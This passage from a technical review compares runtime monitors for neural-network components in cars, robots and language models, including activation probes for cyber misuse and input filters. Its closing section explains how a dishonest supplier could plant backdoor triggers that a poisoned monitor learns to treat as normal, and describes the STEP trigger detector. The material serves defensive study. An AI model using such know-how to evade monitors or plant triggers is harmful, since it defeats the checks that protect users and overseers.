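The ensembles' lead over SelfOracle and ThirdEye was statistically significant. The advantage of 50 networks over ten is less clear because it comes entirely from extreme weather, where the 50-network ensemble had 100% precision and the smaller ensembles had 42%. The ten-network ensemble scored higher on the other two sets. SelfOracle beat the ensembles of five and ten networks in extreme weather, although Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles outperform the other monitors under all conditions.

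Monte Carlo dropout needs a network with active dropout layers, yet its average F3 was only one point above SelfOracle's, a difference that was not statistically significant. It caught more failures than SelfOracle but also raised many more false alarms.

### When SelfOracle and ThirdEye change places

SelfOracle scored 92 in extreme weather and ThirdEye 66, but on faulty models SelfOracle scored 57 and ThirdEye 84. The likely reason is that snow at night changes the camera image, while a badly trained network can fail on an ordinary image. The timing of the alarms supports this explanation. The next table shows the share of faulty-model failures that each monitor caught at different times before the car left the road.

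| Monitor | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 82% | 49% | 41% |
| ThirdEye | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 97% | 81% |

In the last second before a failure, the car is probably already leaving its lane, so the view has become unfamiliar and SelfOracle detects it, but by then it is too late to do much. ThirdEye caught nine in ten of these failures three seconds ahead.

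In extreme weather, the two monitors caught almost the same share of failures, 95% and 94%. ThirdEye did worse because only 19% of its alarms were correct, compared with 72% for SelfOracle. Internals therefore seem to help most when the component is at fault and the scene looks normal, since a strange scene can be detected from the image alone.

The PilotNet experiment in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* shows a similar pattern. At steering angles below 30 degrees, the failure predictor caught 42% of large errors with maps of influential pixels and 18% with camera images. Between 60 and 90 degrees, it caught 68% with either input. The driving network was generally poor at sharp turns, which are visible in the camera images.

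The 2024 comparison used a different threshold for each monitor, which weakens the conclusion. Grewal and colleagues report each monitor at the threshold that gave it the best results, a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5% for ThirdEye and 1% for SelfOracle. ThirdEye's looser threshold could explain part of both gaps. In SelfOracle's original test, increasing the tolerated rate from 1% to 5% raised recall from 56% to 77%.

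The researchers also chose the best settings using the same failures they used for the final scores. They tried 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles but only one configuration each of SelfOracle and ThirdEye, which gave the uncertainty methods more chances to score well by luck. The precision figures are hard to interpret because the paper describes false alarms as coming from ordinary sunny drives in one passage and from the unusual conditions in another.

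ThirdEye did better in its original test. Stocco and colleagues reported that it predicted up to 98% of failures, 30% more than SelfOracle, with an F3 score up to 49% better. On faulty models it predicted 85% more failures than SelfOracle. In the later comparison it still predicted about 11% more failures overall and 67% more on faulty models, but SelfOracle had the higher average F3 because of ThirdEye's false alarms.

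Grewal and colleagues attribute the change in scores to the detection windows. The earlier test used 15-frame windows for recordings with different frame rates, so the windows covered different lengths of time. The later test calculated the frame rate of each recording. Andrea Stocco and Paolo Tonella co-wrote both papers, so rivalry between research groups doesn't explain the lower score. The finding that ThirdEye helps with faulty models held under both methods, which makes it the most credible evidence in the two studies that access to internals improves detection.

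### What the ensembles had access to

The ensembles' success is weaker evidence that access to internals helps than it appears. Grewal and colleagues trained new copies of DAVE-2 on about 32,000 sunny images and kept only the copies that could drive several laps without a failure. The paper's description implies that these copies then scored the recorded images, including images from drives steered by a faulty network.

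If so, the ensemble never received the weights or activations of the network that failed, so it could not have detected signs of trouble inside that network. More likely, the faulty network steered the car into an odd position on the road, and the sound networks disagreed about how to steer from there. This would also explain why the 50-network ensemble caught fewer of these failures three seconds ahead than ThirdEye did.

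The ensemble scored 94 against SelfOracle's 75, and both monitors work from camera images and learned from the training data. SelfOracle learned to reconstruct the images, while the ensemble learned to steer from them. An unusual cloud can make the reconstruction worse without affecting the steering, so disagreement about steering among the ensemble's members is more relevant to safety.

The ensembles still required the training images and the architecture of DAVE-2. An integrator might not need the exact architecture, since Grewal and colleagues mention ensembles of different architectures as an option, but they did not test one.

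### Time and memory

For ensembles, measurements that Grewal and colleagues made on a desktop processor without a graphics card contradict the usual objection that white-box monitors require too much computation.

| Monitor | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 2.5 ms | Not reported |
| Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 ms | 1.37 GB |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 13.6 ms | About 0.6 GB |
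| SelfOracle | 12.8 ms | 27.6 GB |
| ThirdEye | 105 times as long as an ensemble | 7.3 GB |

The five-network ensemble was about five times as fast as SelfOracle. ThirdEye was far slower than the other methods because it computes a new attention map for every image. If its 105-fold slowdown is relative to the smallest ensemble, ThirdEye needs about 260 milliseconds per image and can check fewer than four images a second.

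These figures depend heavily on the size of the component. A copy of DAVE-2 takes up only 4.7 megabytes, and the test computer ran the copies in parallel. A network with billions of parameters may already fill the memory of the vehicle's computer, and five copies would need five times as much. SelfOracle's 27.6 gigabytes is probably due to its implementation, since an autoencoder for small images has no obvious need for so much memory. Training takes additional computation, and the study required 138 networks for its ensembles.

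### Predictive value and added value

The 2024 study compared the monitors with each other, which cannot show whether ThirdEye catches failures that SelfOracle misses. Their opposite strengths suggest that a combination might beat either one, but Grewal and colleagues did not test combinations. They expected that adding Monte Carlo dropout to SelfOracle or ThirdEye would not beat an ensemble, because it would need more computing resources. However, higher resource use does not limit a monitor's accuracy.

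An integrator deciding whether to ask a supplier for activations already has the component's outputs and the state of the vehicle. It needs to know how much the activations would improve a monitor that uses those. If B is the information the integrator already has and Z is the internal information, then

added value = AUROC(B and Z together) − AUROC(B).

The predictive value of the internals is AUROC(Z), and it can be high even when their added value is zero. Suppose a planner produces 1,000 paths, 200 of which contain a sharp turn. Half of the paths with a sharp turn end in failure, as do 5% of the others. A probe that only recognises sharp turns has an AUROC of about 0.80, but it adds nothing to a monitor that receives the planned path, because the path already shows any sharp turn.

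*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) measured both quantities for two networks. One of them, LaneSegNet, maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras. A frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes that were matched to real ones were off by more than half a metre on average. The output monitor received 167 numbers calculated from the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, their curvature and whether two lanes nearly coincided.

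VAD plans a car's path for the next three seconds. Its output monitor received 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the driving command and six planned positions. The internal monitor received 512 numbers from the layer where VAD represents its plan. Both monitors used small neural networks, trained on labelled failures, to turn these numbers into a risk score.

| Failure | Internals alone | Outputs alone, or with vehicle state | Both |
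|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes off by more than 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Path on average more than 2 m from the human driver's | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Path more than 1 m to the side of the driver's | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading more than 10 degrees from the driver's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The internals predicted every failure well, but adding them to outputs and vehicle state never produced a statistically significant improvement. The practical difference was also small. VAD failed on 31.4% of frames when collisions also counted as failures. Rejecting the fifth of frames predicted to be riskiest reduced the failure rate among the rest to 20.0% with internals, 17.1% with outputs and vehicle state, and 17.6% with all three.

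The test found no clear gain from the internal features. The results rule out a large gain, but a gain of one or two hundredths is still possible. For the lane map, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.035 to +0.008. When Advani and colleagues repeated the training five times, the average change was +0.006 and the interval ran from −0.016 to +0.027.

The internals scored lower than outputs that the network calculates from them. VAD derives its path from its internal representation and the driving command, so an ideal monitor with those two inputs could do at least as well as one with only the path and the command. But the monitors in the audit were small networks with a limited set of examples. They had to find the useful pattern among 512 internal numbers, while the planned path contains much of it in 12. The results therefore measure what a modest monitor can learn from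 each source, which is also what an integrator would care about.

Learning from failures was essential for the internal monitors. Advani and colleagues also tried scores that measure only how unusual the internal values are. The best of these scores reached 0.729 for the lane map, but for the planner they all fell between 0.50 and 0.53, which is close to guessing.

With a weaker baseline, the internals would have appeared to improve detection. When a failure meant either a path far from the driver's or a new collision, a monitor using the internals reached 0.844. A monitor with only the vehicle's motion and command reached 0.753, and one with only the planned path and command reached 0.815. The monitor with the motion, planned path and command reached 0.900.

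### Whether the planned path gave away the answer

Most of the planner's failures in the audit are defined by the distance between its path and the human driver's path. The output monitor received the planner's path, which is one of the two paths being compared. If the planned path stopped abruptly at high speed, for example, the monitor could flag a likely difference from the human's path without interpreting the scene.

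Advani and colleagues therefore tested failures that depend on information hidden from the output monitor. Determining whether the path touches the road boundary requires a map of the road. The output monitor had no map but still scored 0.818, against 0.780 for the internals monitor. Determining whether the path comes within a metre of another vehicle or a pedestrian requires their future positions. The two monitors were about equal on this test, at 0.703 and 0.705. A more elaborate monitor that received VAD's internal descriptions of 32 nearby road users did no better, at 0.697.

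Circularity therefore does not fully explain the output monitor's success. But the low scores for near misses show that neither monitor is good at detecting danger from other road users, even though VAD must represent those road users internally to plan around them.

Heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can also score highly by recognising turns. The driving command alone predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.795. Among strongly curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance, because both the internal and the output monitors had mainly learned to recognise turns.

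The audit covers two networks and relatively simple monitors. It used recorded drives, so a bad plan never moved the car or changed the next camera image. A plan that touches the boundary is a misprediction that could plausibly lead to danger, but the audit does not show whether a controller would have corrected it. Advani and colleagues cite earlier work that found a car's own motion to be unusually informative in the dataset they used for VAD, so the output monitor may have performed better there than it would elsewhere. They also did not test deliberately faulty networks, where ThirdEye had its clearest advantage.

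### A comparison on robot arms

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for internals in robots. The study monitored π0.5, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Its probe uses the network's activations to estimate how much of the task remains and raises an alarm when the robot falls behind schedule. The study compared the probe with other monitors on 600 simulated attempts, half of which failed.

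Monitors that used internals had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.93, compared with 0.87 and 0.88 for two monitors of the camera images and 0.48 and 0.79 for two monitors of the planned actions. However, unlike the action monitors, some of the internal monitors learned from failures. The study didn't test whether adding internals improves a monitor that already has the images and actions.

One of its experiments comes closer to measuring what a component's own internals contribute. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the activations of PaliGemma, the publicly available image-and-text model on which π0.5 is built. This probe had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the one trained on π0.5's activations. Most of the useful signal was available from the public model, and the remaining 0.05 probably reflects what π0.5 had learned about controlling a robot.

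### Evidence from language models

With language models, researchers can test part of the question more cleanly by running the same model again on a slightly altered conversation. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two answers, with and without a hint that favoured one of them. For example, the model judged whether the writer of an online post was in the wrong, and the hint was an answer suggested by the user. The monitor then had to tell from the run with the hint whether the model would have answered differently without it.

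Some monitors were trained on the model's internal values from the original run. Others were trained on the same model's internal values as it processed an altered version of the conversation, which was paraphrased, packed into one message, or given an extra instruction at the start. These controls preserve most of what a reader could learn from the conversation, but not the exact calculations that produced the answer.

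The original activations gave an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98 on four models. The strongest control scored 0.004 to 0.014 lower, and for one model the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The gap was about 0.01 in a second task, in which a model reviewed code changes and the data contained an instruction to accept them.

In about one in seven test cases, paraphrasing the question changed the answer the model gave without the hint. The original activations often helped more in these cases, which were harder for all the monitors. In many of them, the model was probably close to giving a different answer, so the details of one run mattered more. An average over all cases hides this advantage, just as an average over all driving failures can hide a monitor's success with faulty networks.

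The study also included a simple monitor that uses only the probabilities of the two possible answers. An integrator could build it without access to internals if the model returned those probabilities. On the hint task, it came within 0.013 to 0.046 of the original activations. On the code reviews, it was 0.38 worse for one model and slightly better for another, although the second difference could not be distinguished from zero. Its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower in cases sensitive to paraphrasing than in the other cases.

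An important limitation for integrators is that all the controls reran the same model and used its activations, so they required its weights. The results show that a monitor can usually work without the original run, but not that it can work without the model's internals. Oldfield and colleagues did not train a separate monitor on the text alone.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe that reads activations with three language models that read the conversation text, including Kimi K3. The probe checks whether users of another language model, Beam, are asking for or receiving help with cyberattacks. The researchers divided each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. They set thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

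| Result at the fixed threshold | Activation probe | Kimi K3 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe caught 20 percentage points more of the harmful chunks but only 1.5 points more of the harmful sessions, because a text monitor that misses one harmful step in a session can still catch another. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, but it was still ahead at equal false-alarm rates. On isolated requests, all three text monitors did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

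The probe learned from more than a million labelled chunks, while the text monitors received only written instructions. The labels came from a language model that read the conversations in several steps, so in principle the text contained enough information to decide whether a chunk was harmful. A text monitor trained on the same labels might have matched the probe. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's specialisation helps explain its lead over general-purpose models.

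The strongest argument for using activations here is that they require little extra computation. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and uses values that Beam already calculates. With a dedicated extra graphics card, it reduced the number of words Beam could produce per second by 0.6%, and it could raise an alarm in the middle of an answer. A second large language model would have to process the whole conversation again. This advantage would matter less in a car if the alternative were a monitor of 24 numbers.

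### What a decisive experiment would need

In all these studies, internals predict failures well on their own. Their advantage is largest over monitors with little information or no training, such as SelfOracle on faulty models or a text monitor given only written instructions. The advantage disappears in the driving audit, where the competing monitor was trained on the same failures and had access to both the outputs and the vehicle's state.

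Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how each study defines failure. Monitoring images works better when weather causes the failure, and monitoring internals works better when the network itself is faulty. The driving audit tested a strong baseline on well-trained networks, while the 2024 comparison tested a weak baseline on faulty ones. No study here tests a strong baseline on a faulty network. When a car driven by a faulty DAVE-2 starts to drift, the steering angles and the car's distance from the lane centre might reveal the problem as early as an attention map does.

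To settle whether access to internals improves detection, researchers could let one component control a vehicle in a simulator and record the component's outputs and activations along with the vehicle's state. They would label each moment by whether the vehicle broke a safety requirement in the next few seconds. They would then train the same monitor with and without the activations, test both versions on complete drives held out from training, and compare the share of violations each caught at the same false-alarm rate. They would report results separately for severe weather, mild weather and faulty networks, since an average could hide a benefit that appears in only one of these cases.

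The experiment would also need a version in which the monitor receives activations from a public network run on the same images. If those activations helped as much as the component's own, the integrator would need better image features rather than access to the supplier's internals.

Such a test would require many failures. If two monitors have AUROCs near 0.9 and the errors in these estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the uncertainty in the difference between the AUROCs would be about ±0.016 with 265 independent failures, by a standard approximation. That is larger than the gain Oldfield and colleagues found. Reducing the uncertainty to ±0.005 would take about 2,600 failures, and researchers would need that many for each cause of failure they wanted to judge separately.

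## What an integrator can detect without the supplier's data or internals

SelfOracle's autoencoder learns what is normal from the component's training images, but an autoencoder can learn from any collection of images. An integrator that operates the taxiing aircraft could train one on recordings of its own runs, without the supplier's data. An alarm would then mean that an image is unlike those recordings, whether or not the component has learned to handle it.

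Suppose the supplier trained the network on clear and snowy runways by day, while the integrator recorded clear runways by day and by night.

| Condition | Supplier's training data | Integrator's recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Yes | Yes | No alarm, and the network probably copes |
| Snow by day | Yes | No | Alarm, although the network probably copes |
| Clear night | No | Yes | No alarm, although the network may fail |
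| Fog | No | No | Alarm, and the network may fail |

The missing alarm at night is the dangerous case. The integrator can guard against it by letting its working copy of the component steer during the recordings and keeping only the runs in which the aircraft stayed within its limits. The monitor then compares new images with images from conditions in which the whole system has worked. These recordings may be a better reference for a safety monitor than the training data, which can include images the network never learned to handle.

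DeepRoad and DeepGuard can also use the integrator's recordings in place of the supplier's training images, since they too compare images, although DeepGuard still needs trial runs with crashes. An ensemble can use the recordings only if they come with correct answers, such as the aircraft's true position, from which new networks can learn. Activation boxes, ThirdEye and the Gaussian-process monitor cannot work this way, because new images cannot replace missing activations or gradients. The published tests of SelfOracle, DeepRoad and DeepGuard used the driving networks' own training images or others from the same collection, so nobody knows how much accuracy these methods lose with an integrator's recordings.

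### General-purpose encoders

An integrator with too few recordings to train a good autoencoder can instead use a public encoder, such as one of the vision foundation models mentioned earlier, to turn images into lists of features. The integrator then needs the recordings only to learn which features are normal.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested several such encoders, including CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a written description. They used only the part of each model that processes images. Their simplest score compares the new image's features f with the average features m of the reference images:

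c = (f · m) / (‖f‖ ‖m‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and a low value marks an unusual image. The monitor needs to store only the average, about a thousand numbers. A stronger version uses a normalizing flow, a type of neural network, for the density estimate described earlier.

The next table gives the AUROC for separating familiar street scenes from four kinds of unfamiliar ones. The energy score and GradNorm, which uses gradients, were computed from a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The other two monitors had no access to that network.

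| Monitor | Real objects on the road | Artificially inserted objects | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CLIP, small encoder, with flow | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Grounding DINO with flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Grounding DINO did best throughout, but it has a larger encoder. The small CLIP encoder, which has the same basic architecture as the monitored network, did worse than GradNorm in fog and rain. The rain in this test was artificial, with drops on the lens. In photographs of real rainy streets, Grounding DINO with a flow accepted about 35% of the images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

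These results show that an input monitor can work without the component's internals. They do not show that it can work without the supplier's data, because Keser and colleagues used the monitored network's own training set as the reference. An integrator would have to repeat the test with its own recordings.

The link between unfamiliar images and errors was also modest. Keser and colleagues tested networks trained on the Cityscapes dataset on street scenes from India. Discarding the least familiar three quarters of the images raised one network's average overlap between predicted and true regions from 43.6% to 49.4%. A vehicle that rejected that many images could rarely drive, and the network would still make many errors on the rest.

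Encoders can also help monitor sequences of events. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that checks rules about the order of events directly on an encoder's features. In robot-manipulation tasks, the method's verdicts agreed closely with what actually happened. An integrator could use such a rule to check that a robot grips a cup before lifting it, without training a separate detector for each step.

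### Surrogates learned from queries

A monitor that only compares images uses no information about the component. The integrator can get some by sending the component many inputs and training a second model, called a surrogate, to reproduce its outputs. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, lists this as a way to examine a black box.

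Surrogates can be accurate when the component has few inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained 8 models to predict outcomes after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. They also made 24 copies with a deliberate flaw, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. The language model GPT-6 Astra could send each model data on imaginary patients but saw only the predictions. It then wrote a surrogate and a list of suspected problems.

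The surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions on average, and 94.1% for neural networks. For the two unaltered neural networks, access to the weights raised the figure only from 94.7% to 95.1%. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts, and all three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A program written to look for the three known kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named these kinds, so the test does not show how well it would find a flaw nobody had anticipated.

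Most of the reported problems were not serious. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them, and 60% of those failed a test they had set in advance. Many of the reports that failed described real but tiny steps in a model's predictions, and 15% of the 1,089 described something they could not find in the model. An integrator would have to test each suspected weakness with further queries before turning it into an alarm rule.

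A camera image has many thousands of inputs, so the accuracy on 25 inputs does not apply to TinyTaxiNet. The integrator could instead vary a few simulator settings, such as cloud cover and time of day, and learn how the component's errors depend on them. Torfah and colleagues similarly learned a decision tree from 500 taxiing simulations, but their tree predicts violations of the safety requirement instead of the component's errors.

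Comparing the component with its surrogate while the vehicle moves has limited use, because a perfect surrogate would repeat every mistake and never disagree with the component. Some methods therefore use the surrogate to estimate uncertainty. *Dirichlet uncertainty wrappers for actionable algorithm accuracy accountability and auditability* (2019) adds an uncertainty score to a purchased text classifier that returns only probabilities, so that the buyer can reject doubtful texts. *Surrogate uncertainty estimation for your time series forecasting black-box* (2023) uses a Gaussian process surrogate to estimate the uncertainty of forecasts. Its estimates were on average better than those from an ensemble, but the method fits the surrogate to the forecaster's training sample.

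Surrogates can also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. *Classifier Surrogates* (2024) imitates a classifier from particle physics with networks that estimate their own uncertainty. When the researchers distorted three input quantities in turn, only one version's uncertainty clearly rose each time. Another version's uncertainty rose only when they distorted the number of particles. A surrogate's uncertainty depends on which inputs the integrator has tried, and the component may have learned to handle inputs that the surrogate was never trained on, as with the snowy runway.

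### Consistency over time and between sensors

Some monitors need no examples of normal images because they check whether several pieces of information can all be true. On the taxiing aircraft, the change in distance from the centreline over a short time Δt should be close to

v · sin(θ) · Δt,

where v is the aircraft's speed and θ is its angle to the line. At 5 metres per second and 5 degrees, the aircraft moves sideways by 0.44 metres in one second. If the network reports 1 metre and then 2.5 metres a second later, 1.06 metres of the change have no physical explanation. The monitor needs the network's outputs, the speed and a heading from a compass.

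The check cannot detect a constant error. If the network follows an imaginary line from the start of a run, its estimates change exactly as they should. The check could detect a switch from the real line to the imaginary one, because the estimated distance would suddenly jump.

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys some monitors that suit an integrator. One compares a classifier's probabilities before and after a small change to the image. Another checks whether the edges in the camera image line up with those in the component's depth map and in its division of the scene into objects. The survey also includes activation boxes, which record neuron values during training, although the monitors it covers supposedly need no training-time data. It counts Monte Carlo dropout as output monitoring, although that method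 needs active dropout layers.

A second sensor can reveal errors that remain steady over time. For example, a position source independent of the camera would immediately expose the imaginary line. However, *TRIM* (2026) notes that installing sensors only for monitoring is not always worth the cost in production vehicles. It also notes that a detector that misses an object may output nothing about it, which leaves no confidence score to check, but a radar echo where the camera network reports an empty road would still be a warning.

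Disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes predicting the current scene from earlier scenes and the car's own motion, then comparing each sensor's data with the prediction. If the camera data differ greatly from the prediction and the radar data differ little, the camera is probably at fault. A monitor needs this comparison if it has to choose which sensor to follow, but not if it only has to stop the vehicle.

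Newer driving models also explain their plans in words, which the integrator can check against the planned path. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the two match. The information given to this judge mattered more than the size of the model. Claude Opus 5.5 had an F1 score of 0.61 when given only the path's coordinates and 0.82 when also given the lane positions. A far smaller model given the lane positions scored 0.71. In human judgements of the same cases, mismatches were related to unsafe paths, but the check can miss a dangerous plan that the driving model describes accurately and then carries out.

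### Drift detectors

A drift detector checks whether the whole stream of inputs has changed since the component entered service, whereas the monitors described so far check one moment or one short sequence. Piano, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Drift Detection for Black Box Deep Learning Models*, tested drift detection without the monitored model's internals, including a case where they treated both its architecture and its training data as unknown. The detector can use a small sample from the beginning of operation as the reference for comparing later inputs.

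Their detector converts images into features with a public encoder and compares the current distribution of features with the reference by the Hellinger distance. For two distributions p and q over the same set of bins, this distance is

H = √(1 − Σ √(p_i · q_i)).

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If half of the reference images were bright and half dark, and 90% of the current images are bright, the distance is 0.32.

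Piano and colleagues compared windows of 1,000 images, gradually mixing in new ones. They conclude that the detector is reliable when more than 20% of the images in a window are new. At 10%, the results varied widely. In one test with handwritten digits, features from an encoder trained on other images gave an AUROC of 0.59, while the monitored model's own features gave 1.00.

Public features can also react to harmless changes, giving the integrator a needless alarm. In one experiment, adding background pictures to invoices barely affected the model that divided the invoices into parts. When 20% of the invoices were altered, features from a public encoder detected the change with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.54 for the model's own features. The model had apparently learned to ignore the backgrounds.

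A drift detector is also too slow to stop an accident. At 10 frames a second, a window of 1,000 images lasts 100 seconds. New conditions take 20 seconds to fill a fifth of it, but the aircraft in the earlier example reaches its limit in just over 11 seconds. The method suits slower decisions, such as when to test the component again after a change of season or airport.

### Text classifiers for language models

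When the component is a language model, the integrator can place a separate classifier in front of it to read each message and block dangerous requests. The classifier needs no information from the model's supplier, and public ones such as Llama Guard are already trained. In the cyber-misuse study described earlier, models that read only the text caught nearly as many harmful sessions as a probe on activations.

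Such a classifier detects only the risks its developers defined. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) use several safety judges in *aiXamine*, a platform for testing language models, because they find that a judge's ability to recognise bad answers is often specific to one list of risks. They also report that Google's filter Model Armor blocked messages about code from the language model Fanar-7B, which affected a significant share of that model's messages. An integrator building a programming assistant would have to test for such false alarms on its own users' requests.

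Like SelfOracle, a text classifier works independently of the component. It gives a request the same score whether the model behind it would refuse or comply, so it will block some requests the model would have handled safely and miss harmless-looking ones that this particular model handles badly.

The table below lists what the substitutes require.

| Method | To build | To run |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on own recordings | Many recordings of normal operation | Each new image |
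| General-purpose encoder | A public encoder and fewer recordings | Each new image |
| Surrogate | Many queries to the component | Each new input |
| Consistency check | Knowledge of how the quantities are related | Outputs over time, or a second sensor |
| Drift detector | A public encoder and a sample from early operation | A window of recent images |
| Text classifier | A public classifier and sample requests to test it | Each new message |

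### The cost of a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Most of these monitors return a score and need a threshold. SelfOracle calculates its threshold from a fitted gamma curve, which becomes unreliable at very low false-alarm rates. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold without assuming a particular curve.

The integrator first collects n normal runs that it did not use to build the monitor, and notes the highest score in each. It needs whole runs because neighbouring frames are too similar to count as separate evidence. It then sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and uses as its threshold the one in position

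k = ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉,

where ε is the false-alarm rate it will tolerate per run and the brackets mean rounding up.

The rule works because a new run that resembles the old ones is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. With 99 old runs, the new run has a 1% chance of scoring highest. With 98, the chance is 1 in 99, which is slightly too high. In general, k cannot be larger than n, so the integrator needs at least 1/ε − 1 runs. The table shows how much data this requires for taxiing runs of 200 seconds.

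| Tolerated false alarms | Fewest normal runs | Taxiing time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of runs | 19 | 1.1 hours |
| 1% of runs | 99 | 5.5 hours |
| 0.1% of runs | 999 | 55.5 hours |
| 0.01% of runs | 9,999 | 555.5 hours |

The minimum number of runs gives a rather loose guarantee, because the 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the integrator might have collected. For any one set, the true rate has a 14% chance of being above 2%. With 999 runs and the same 1% tolerance, the threshold becomes the tenth-highest score, and that chance falls below 1%.

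The guarantee also no longer holds if conditions change after calibration. A monitor calibrated in summer may raise false alarms on far more than 1% of winter runs.

The calculation bounds only false alarms because it uses only normal runs. For example, a monitor that gives every run a random score, with a threshold set on 99 normal runs, raises false alarms in 1% of normal runs, as calculated, but also catches only 1% of failures. How many failures a monitor catches depends on whether its scores rise before a failure, which cannot be determined from normal runs alone.

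To bound the rate of missed failures, the integrator has to calibrate on examples of failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use a simulator to tune warning systems for drivers and for robots that grasp objects. With as few as 1/ε examples, they can guarantee that at most a fraction ε of unsafe situations go without an alert. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the formula for k to earlier error states instead of normal runs. The formula sets a distance, and the monitor warns when the robot's state comes within that distance of one of these errors. A lower miss rate requires a larger distance, which can cause more false alarms.

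This kind of calibration takes many runs for a reliable component. If the component fails once in 10,000 runs, the integrator would need about 990,000 ordinary runs to collect 99 failures. At 200 seconds each, that is 55,000 hours of simulated taxiing. Searching for difficult scenarios finds failures sooner, but those failures may differ from the ones that occur in service, and the guarantee requires them to be alike.

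A looser bound on misses can still be useful, because the chance of a failure without a warning is the failure rate times the miss rate. If a component fails in 5% of runs and the monitor misses at most 10% of those failures, at most 0.5% of runs end in a failure without a warning. Nine recorded failures are enough for the 10% bound.

### When the supplier may be dishonest

A supplier, or someone who tampered with its data, may also have deliberately caused the component to fail on certain inputs. In a backdoor attack, the component learns to behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the input, such as a particular sticker on a road sign, and then to give the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor because the trigger rarely appears by chance.

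A monitor built on the supplier's data may fail to detect the trigger. If many training images contain the trigger sticker, an autoencoder can learn to reconstruct it like any other part of the scene, so images with the sticker look normal to the monitor. This is an inference from how autoencoders work, not a result from an experiment on poisoned monitors.

Training the autoencoder on the integrator's own recordings avoids the poisoned images, but the autoencoder can still miss the trigger. Suppose the sticker covers 1% of the image and the autoencoder reconstructs it badly, with an average squared error of 0.25. In SelfOracle's worked example, this would raise the error of a typical image from 0.038 to 0.040, well below the 5% threshold of 0.056. Detecting a trigger usually requires observing how the component reacts to it.

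#### Screening each input

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of unsafe inputs for speech models, such as those that recognise a speaker or a spoken command. The detector needs only the model's predicted label. It changes each recording in several ways and checks whether the label changes too.

Some of the changes destroy the recording's content by mixing in other speech. This often changes the label of an ordinary recording, but a strong trigger can keep the label the same. Other changes preserve the content and alter only the acoustics, for example by adding noise or simulating another room. An ordinary recording usually keeps its label under these changes, but a fragile trigger may stop working, so that the label reverts to the correct one. The detector therefore looks for labels that are unusually stable when the content is destroyed or unusually unstable when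 only the acoustics change.

For each recording, STEP makes 15 mixtures and 11 acoustic changes, which require 26 additional queries. Two anomaly detectors, trained only on harmless recordings, score the two sets of responses. STEP then combines the scores, giving more weight to the score that varies less among harmless recordings.

STEP had an average AUROC of 0.979 against seven kinds of backdoor in a speaker-recognition model. It needed both treatments, because mixing alone scored 0.57 on a trigger based on the emotional tone of the voice, and acoustic changes alone scored 0.90 on a fixed tone that mixing detected almost perfectly. STEP also detected every working trigger that the researchers played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded with three phones.

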